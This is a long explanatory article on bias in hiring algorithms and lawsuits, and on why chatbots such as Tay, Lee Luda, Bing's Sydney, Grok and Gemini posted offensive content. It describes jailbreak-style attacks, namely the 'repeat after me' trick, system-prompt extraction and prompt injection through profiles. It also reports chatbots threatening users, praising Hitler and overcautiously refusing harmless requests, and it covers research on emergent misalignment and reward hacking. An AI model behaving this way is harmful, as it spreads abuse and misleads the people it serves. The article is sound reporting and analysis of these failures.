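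Suppose a program has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 300 of them and 200 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The program flags 240 of them and 160 people who don't, so its false positive rate is 160/600, or 27%. People who don't reoffend are therefore much more likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group, even though the precision and miss rates are the same. Equalising the false positive rates would make the precision or the miss rates differ. All three measures can match only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the program produces no false positives.

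Both sides' numbers were correct. Base rates account for most, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false positive rate would have been about 27% by the identity, compared with the actual 23%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the program missing a larger share of white reoffenders.

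Which measure should matter is a moral question, so the identity can't settle it. The base rates are also open to doubt, because they count new charges, which depend partly on policing. A score can therefore be equally precise for both groups when predicting charges and still be unfair as a prediction of behaviour.

Bias is harder for employers to measure. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines an "equal opportunity difference" as the gap between two groups in the share of suitable people whom a tool selects. Calculating it requires knowing which rejected applicants were suitable, but the employer never saw them work. Disputes about hiring therefore rely mostly on selection rates and on tests designed so that the applicants are equally suitable.

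### Matched applications

In a matched-application audit, researchers send applications with equivalent qualifications and vary a signal of identity, usually the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 with invented résumés sent to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

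These audits can detect discrimination that the four-fifths rule misses. Employers in the later experiment contacted roughly a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 2.1 percentage points gives a ratio of about 0.9, which passes the rule. Yet the researchers had assigned the names, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. Conversely, a tool that receives no names can fail the rule badly, as some of the pymetrics models did.

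Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now read résumés, so researchers can test them on thousands of matched pairs in an afternoon. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no for each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

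GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It treated the two candidates alike in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results would lose significance after correcting for the number of models tested. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the largest gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with complete data favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

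Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that companies overcorrected in later training. The explanation is plausible, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so they have little evidence about the earlier generation. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, and an employer might well leave it on.

Another experiment found an advantage for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions,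 by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Part of that gap comes from the researchers' wording. They described women with words like "empathetic" and men with words like "decisive", because real descriptions often differ in this way. When they used identical wording on 300 résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior expert role. Race had a less consistent effect.

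The two results may be compatible. A model that picks whom to call back is choosing between candidates, but a model that suggests a salary may be predicting what employers pay, and they pay men more. An employer who used one model for both tasks could interview slightly more women and offer them slightly lower salaries than men.

Other experiments also found biases in several directions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reports that Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all preferred women. The same paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

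Karvonen and Marks reported in 2025 that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once they added realistic context to the prompt. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. This sensitivity to context is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a measure of bias in a real hiring system. An employer's own prompt, criteria and recruiters could change the size or direction of the gap, so a useful audit would have to test the system as the employer runs it.

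### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American lawsuit over hiring software has produced several important rulings but, so far, no finding on whether the software is biased. Workday sells a platform that employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. According to the trade publication HR Dive, some rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that no person had made the decision. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports the plaintiffs' argument that this could have acted as a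 proxy for race.

Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, so Mobley first needed a legal basis for suing it. Federal discrimination law also covers employment agencies and employers' agents. According to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But Lin accepted that it could be an agent. If customers had handed over to Workday the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, it could be liable for how it did that job. A vendor whose software only applied the employer's own criteria would have a stronger defence.

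Lin dismissed the claims that Workday meant to discriminate. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims may choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a standard close to mere plausibility. Its only consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the case, though newspaper headlines made it sound like a verdict. Workday had objected that the group could run to "hundreds of millions" of people. It said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications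 had been rejected through its system, according to the blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the lawsuit.

Private plaintiffs have had to pursue the case with little federal help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

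The plaintiffs suing Workday have found evidence harder to get than favourable rulings. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over its internal bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday told HR Dive that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The judge also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand that data from its customers. Some customers, when asked by the plaintiffs, had told them to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to the diversity reports that Workday files about its own workforce.

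The ruling of 22 June 2026 widened the legal basis of the case. Lin held that California's employment discrimination law could apply even to applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin also let a disability claim continue, in which a plaintiff who has asthma and survived cancer alleges that screening tools can pick up clues such as medical leave. She threw out one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that treated Workday as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring, since both went beyond what she had allowed the plaintiffs to add. In July she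 refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. They cited a Workday witness's figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through the platform in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with those odds on every application would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting no offer from 100 applications. But applicants' chances vary widely, and people with very long runs of rejections are the most likely to sue, so Mobley's record is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence about the software.

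Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that, for most of those people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that description is accurate, it is a serious weakness, because without ages nobody can calculate even the simple ratio in the invented example above.

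Another of Workday's arguments is less convincing. The company notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end in rejection or silence, so this comparison could easily miss a real effect. A better comparison would track the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on.

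Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the decisions. It has acknowledged that one feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares applicants' skills with a job posting and labels the match from "strong" to "low". No one has yet proved that those labels put older, Black, female or disabled applicants at a disadvantage, or that employers rejected anyone because of them.

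### When the rule is written down

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup required no statistical analysis. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant uncovered the pattern by applying twice with identical details except for the date of birth. The application with the real date was rejected, and the one with a more recent date led to an interview offer.

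This was a matched-application audit with a single pair, similar to the test Evans ran on the St George's program. One pair would be weak evidence against a model that weighs thousands of details, since small changes can alter the result for a borderline applicant. The same pair is much stronger evidence of a fixed cut-off, which would produce the same result every time. If the software worked as the EEOC alleged, the selection rate for women over 55 was zero. An explicit age limit also amounts to intentional discrimination, so the EEOC did not need to argue about disparate impact or which feature had caused a gap.

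In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 applicants whom the EEOC believed the software had rejected because of their age. The company denied wrongdoing, and because the parties settled, no court decided whether it had broken the law.

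## Why have chatbots posted offensive content?

A chatbot can post offensive content even when its code has no bugs. The cause can be its training data, the operator's instructions, the user's messages or, on a social network, other people's posts. The company that runs the chatbot usually holds most of the evidence about which of these was responsible.

### Users who supplied the words

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it after about 16 hours. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability in the bot, but didn't say what the vulnerability was. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat almost anything they typed after "repeat after me", so many of the worst tweets were sentences that users had written.

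According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate racially charged conversation of its own. In one widely reprinted exchange, a user asked only whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's answer mentioned Hitler. Microsoft had expected Tay to improve through interaction, so it may have picked up the theme from earlier users, but the theme could also have come from the original training data. Microsoft never published enough detail to establish the source.

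As precautions, Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. It also already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. Neither the precautions nor that experience prepared the company for people who had organised to make a chatbot praise Hitler. A week after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft put it back online by accident, and the bot repeatedly sent its followers the same message until staff shut it off again.

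### Private messages as training data

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. About 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. Users shared screenshots in which it called lesbians disgusting and made hostile remarks about Black and disabled people. Other replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

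Both problems came from the data used to build Luda. Scatter Lab also ran apps that analysed a couple's messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and estimated how much affection they showed. The country's privacy regulator found that the company had used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people, to develop Luda without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The finished chatbot picked its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so a hateful reply was probably something a real person had typed in private. In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,000).

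Microsoft could have blocked much of the attack on Tay by removing one function. Scatter Lab's problem was harder to fix because a filter for slurs would miss prejudiced sentences made of ordinary words, and filtering would not address the lack of consent from the people who wrote the messages.

### Conversations that ran too long

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and its system prompt contained the code name Sydney, which users soon got it to reveal. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In another conversation, it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

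Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside the intended tone, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. This is plausible because the system prompt makes up less of what the model reads as a chat gets longer. If the prompt has 500 words and each exchange adds 200, then after 30 exchanges the prompt is 500 of 6,500 words, or about 8%. Much of the rest is the chatbot's own earlier output. If that output is already hostile or lovesick, the model is likely to produce more of it, which creates a small feedback loop.

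On 17 February Microsoft limited each chat to five questions, which made the model start afresh before a strange persona could build up. But long chats weren't the only cause. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's instructions, asked the chatbot what it knew about him and received threats within a few messages.

### A changed instruction

An operator can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt in minutes, while retraining the model can take weeks or months. The new prompt affects every later reply. The clearest examples come from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, formerly Twitter, tag Grok in a post and it replies publicly.

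On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with no evidence, when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a question about a pitcher's pay that Grok answered without mentioning baseball. CNBC reporters got similar replies from several accounts, so a single manipulative user can't have been the cause. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the same month, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

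Users had already found a similar change in February, an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock, but Grok's worst failure came less than two months later.

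### Sixteen hours in July 2025

The timeline below combines xAI's account with times from Czopek and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), converted to Pacific time. *Groks instructies*, a page on a personal website, reproduces xAI's full statement, including the time of the shutdown.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
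| Sunday 6 July | Replies from Grok about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood circulate. xAI adds lines to the public system prompt telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | By xAI's account, a software update starts adding old instructions to Grok's input |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
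| Tuesday 8 July, during the day | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 3 pm | A new reply from Grok describes the earlier posts as "an unacceptable error" |
| Tuesday 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI disables Grok on X |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 4 pm | A statement on Grok's account says that xAI is removing the posts |
| Wednesday 9 July | Musk says that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". xAI launches Grok 4, a new model it had already planned |
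| Night of 11–12 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

The best-known exchange began with a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed by floods in Texas "future fascists". When a user asked Grok about a woman in a screenshot, Grok wrongly identified her as Steinberg and added "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. NPR found that the screenshot appears to come from a TikTok video from 2021, four years before the floods.

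When users then asked what the remark about the surname meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. One user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Hitler and, when asked a follow-up question, described rounding people up and sending them to camps. According to CBS News, Grok acknowledged the mistaken identity several times but then kept posting antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation.

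The shutdown looked more gradual to outside observers than it does in xAI's statement. Grok first switched to replying only with images, and later those stopped too.

### How well does xAI's explanation hold up?

xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning code that prepares the input before the model reads it. The update added a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using. By removing and changing lines and rerunning the system, xAI's staff traced the behaviour to three of them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes all three on his blog. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

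xAI described two effects. To be engaging, Grok sometimes set aside its usual values and gave unethical opinions. It also reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The stated times are at least consistent, since 11 pm to 3:13 pm is a little over 16 hours.

But Grok was already posting offensive replies before that update. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a conversation in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominate the leadership of major film studios, and then offered theories about why they promote "cultural subversion". TechCrunch had reported on those replies by 6 July, the day before the update. One user also noticed that the published prompts hadn't changed when Grok's political answers first shifted, so something else must have been involved, perhaps new training or a change in the sources that Grok consulted. xAI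 deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt on 8 July, but its explanation covered only the old instructions.

Musk gave a simpler explanation, saying on 9 July that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated" and later blaming "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. Many users did goad Grok. The question about a historical figure was leading, and neo-Nazi accounts encouraged Grok to recommend a second Holocaust.

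Ha (2025) reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* that the historian Angus Johnston called these explanations "easily falsified". Johnston pointed to a widely shared thread in which Grok was the first to post anything bigoted and persisted despite objections from several users. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* also mentions antisemitic replies without clear prompting. Somebody had to tag Grok to get a reply, but tagging it did not amount to asking for hateful content.

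Johnston's objection weakens Musk's explanation more than xAI's, because a bot instructed to be entertaining and unafraid to offend can post something hateful even when users haven't. But mirroring can't explain that thread, since a bot that mirrored the users it was replying to should have softened its tone when they objected.

On 12 July Musk added a third explanation. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. A foundation model is the large general model underneath a product. In a statement published within a day of that post, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

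Both explanations are probably partly right. Users reported that the private version of Grok behaved normally, and xAI said that its other services were unaffected, so the model alone didn't cause the outburst. But none of the instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, so those associations had to come from the model's training or from posts it had read on X. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers first train such models on unfiltered online text, and that the changes to Grok seemed to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic material. thezvi doubted that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have had a similar effect, which is a reasonable guess. The instructions most likely brought out something the model had already learned.

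Outsiders could check only parts of xAI's account. Screenshots and surviving posts show what Grok wrote, although a user's message can contain invisible instructions that a screenshot doesn't capture. The public prompt was easier to follow, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had described changes to it by 7:53 am Pacific time on 8 July, hours before the shutdown. One of the old instructions, to be "extremely skeptical", had appeared in the prompts that xAI published in May, which supports the claim that the text was old. Nobody outside the company could inspect the upstream code, repeat xAI's experiments or confirm when the update went live. Publishing the system prompt had been xAI's main concession to public scrutiny after the May incident, but it gave no warning this time because other code added the old instructions.

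### How often Grok posts abuse

A scandal shows that a chatbot can produce offensive content, but not how often it does. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 180,000 public conversations involving Grok from March to early October 2025 and ran Grok's replies through software that detects toxic language. The software flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%.

The researchers read the flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely abusive without prompting. Some users had asked it to play a character, such as the rapper Snoop Dogg with added curse words. Others had sworn at it, and it had sworn back while answering the question. xAI blamed similar behavior on its July update, but the researchers found it in a sample covering seven months. Mirroring users' tone therefore seems to be a persistent weakness that the old instructions made worse.

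The 0.09% figure is almost certainly too low. The software found no threats or "identity attacks", even though the period includes July 2025. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. Detection software can also miss a phrase like "every damn time", which contains no slur.

On a large platform, even a very low rate of toxic replies can produce thousands of them. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that Grok answered about 62% of such requests over three months. If 0.09% of those answers were toxic, Grok would have posted roughly 4,000 toxic replies that week. Most would have had few readers, since half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days.

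### Grok in August 2026

Grok's biggest scandal after July 2025 involved sexualised images, but it posted offensive text again in mid-August 2026. Users put provocative statements in their own X profiles and got Grok to repeat them, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which relays a report by the website Futurism. Grok accused Musk, without evidence, of viewing child sexual abuse material and posted a call to kill him.

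When someone asked for an explanation, Grok replied that the cause was "prompt injection", a technique in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, because the model has no special access to the causes of its output. But this account fits what users did. Their trick closely resembles the "repeat after me" trick used on Tay ten years earlier, except that they put the words in a profile instead of a message.

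Other reports from that month could be mistaken for evidence of new offensive posts. Anadolu's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of articles about Grok dated 19 August 2026, covers a Turkish criminal investigation and a Polish complaint to the European Commission, but both date from July 2025, when Grok insulted politicians in the two countries. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) reported that some users of Grok's own website received paragraphs of nonsense that week in August 2026. The replies were not offensive, and Grok's account on X was working normally.

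### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments have identified fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, as another possible cause of hateful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics.

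The researchers then asked unrelated questions, such as which historical figures the model would invite to dinner. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were harmful or hostile. Some praised leading Nazis, and others said AI should enslave humanity. The original model and a version fine-tuned on secure code almost never answered this way. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

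The broad change disappeared when the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a security class, even though the code was the same. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's work, and to have applied it to other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Later work has repeated the finding on newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two of Alibaba's large Qwen models, collecting 30 answers to each of the same eight questions. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models.

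The damage is uneven, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity while reading a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. What goes wrong therefore depends partly on the model developers start with. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule, but found no strong case where a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

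Reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training by exploiting flaws in the task, can have a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that one proposed protection, fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, did not work.

This research probably doesn't explain Grok's offensive posts, although commentators connected the two almost immediately. thezvi quoted one who joked that xAI must have trained the new version on insecure code. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effects should appear wherever a company uses that model, and the private Grok seemed normal. Outsiders can't rule out that xAI fine-tuned a separate version for X. Tay, Lee Luda and Sydney all have more direct explanations.

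The research is more relevant to what Musk planned next. In June 2025 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included many falsehoods, including that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. If xAI had trained a model to assert such things, the experiments suggest that the harm might have spread to other topics.

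### Corrections that overshoot

Chatbots can also produce offensive content when companies overcorrect for bias. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after adding image generation. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms. DiResta notes in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that Google had apparently been trying to prevent the opposite skew, such as showing only men when a user asks for lawyers.

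Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two causes. The first was that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. A varied group is a sensible answer to a request for "a lawyer", which doesn't specify anyone in particular, but for a request for the German army in 1943, the tuning overrode historical facts. The second was that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google brought back images of people in August 2024, at first only for some paying customers.

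In 2018, a Quartz reporter found that Zo, Microsoft's next English-language chatbot after Tay, avoided politics and religion so strictly that it cut off friendly conversations that mentioned Jews, Muslims or the Middle East.

Musk publicly mocked Google over the Gemini images, but xAI had similar difficulty steering Grok. The New York Times tested the chatbot as its instructions changed, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By 11 July 2025, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

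## Is it a system failure when users ask for the abuse?

In late December 2025, people on X began getting Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them half-dressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. Because Grok was carrying out its users' requests, it was harder for xAI to say that the chatbot had gone wrong than it had been when Grok praised Hitler.

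A system malfunctions when it does something its makers did not build it to do, while misuse is when a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. The distinction affects who should answer for the harm and how to prevent a repeat, and some incident databases record whether a harm was intended. But a system that works as designed can still be badly designed, for instance if its makers left out a safeguard against misuse they could have foreseen. The dispute over Grok's images is mostly about whether its makers left out such a safeguard.

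### The feature and the restrictions

Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). An article carried by Newswav reports that X began offering users a feature that altered real photos on 29 December. The New York Times (2026) found that use surged after a post by Elon Musk on 31 December.

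At the start of January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Grok's image feature stayed open to everyone until 9 January, when X restricted it to paying users. On 14 January, X added technical limits on undressing people in photos. Under the final rules, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing everywhere, but blocked newly generated images of that kind only where they are illegal.

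These limits partly worked. In late December, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, had found that about half of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) put the share below 10% by 13–14 January. Some of that fall may have been due to the paywall or to users losing interest, which Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, had predicted.

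AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that people could still use Grok's own website and app to make far more explicit images than Grok produced on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also mentions a Reuters test in which Grok sexualised pictures of people even after users told it the subjects had not consented. The article gives no date for the test, so it is weak evidence about how Grok behaves now.

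### Estimating the number of images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count, which was 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%. CCDH then scaled this up:

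(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 231 images on X. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children corresponds to only 101 images in the sample, or about 0.5%. Over 11 days, the totals average about 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports.

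If CCDH drew its sample at random, allowing for chance would probably put the larger figure between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The figure for children is less certain, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could also inflate it, since 50 adults in the sample wrongly labelled as children would be enough to double it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

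A bigger limitation is that the count includes images regardless of consent. CCDH did not examine the original photos or prompts, or try to determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may show people who wanted the picture, were already wearing swimwear, or don't exist. Indicator noticed adult performers asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures to attract attention. Yet the OECD's incident monitor describes all 3 million images as non-consensual in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary. The total isn't a count of victims either, because users could make many images of one person.

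A separate sample gives some indirect evidence about consent. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 requests from 25 December to 1 January. Of the images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A later AI Forensics policy brief reported that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to somebody else's post, so most users were probably not editing pictures of themselves, although a reply could also concern a celebrity or a cartoon.

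AI Forensics put the share of images showing children at 2%, four times CCDH's figure, but it included images of anyone Google's Gemini model classified as 18 or younger, however they were dressed. CCDH counted only sexualised images of children.

The New York Times and the researcher Genevieve Oh made their own estimates. Oh's work appears in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

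| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | about 273,000 |
| New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | about 200,000 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | not given | about 161,000 |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | not estimated |

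The three daily figures are fairly close, given that they cover different days and use different definitions. At these rates, even if nine out of ten people had agreed to the pictures, Grok would still have been posting at least 16,000 non-consensual images a day.

### Users' abuse or the provider's choice?

xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the users. In a statement that Silverman (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company said that people who tried to make this material had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was at the same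 time defending itself against suits that argue the opposite. Microsoft had likewise blamed an attack by users for Tay's tweets.

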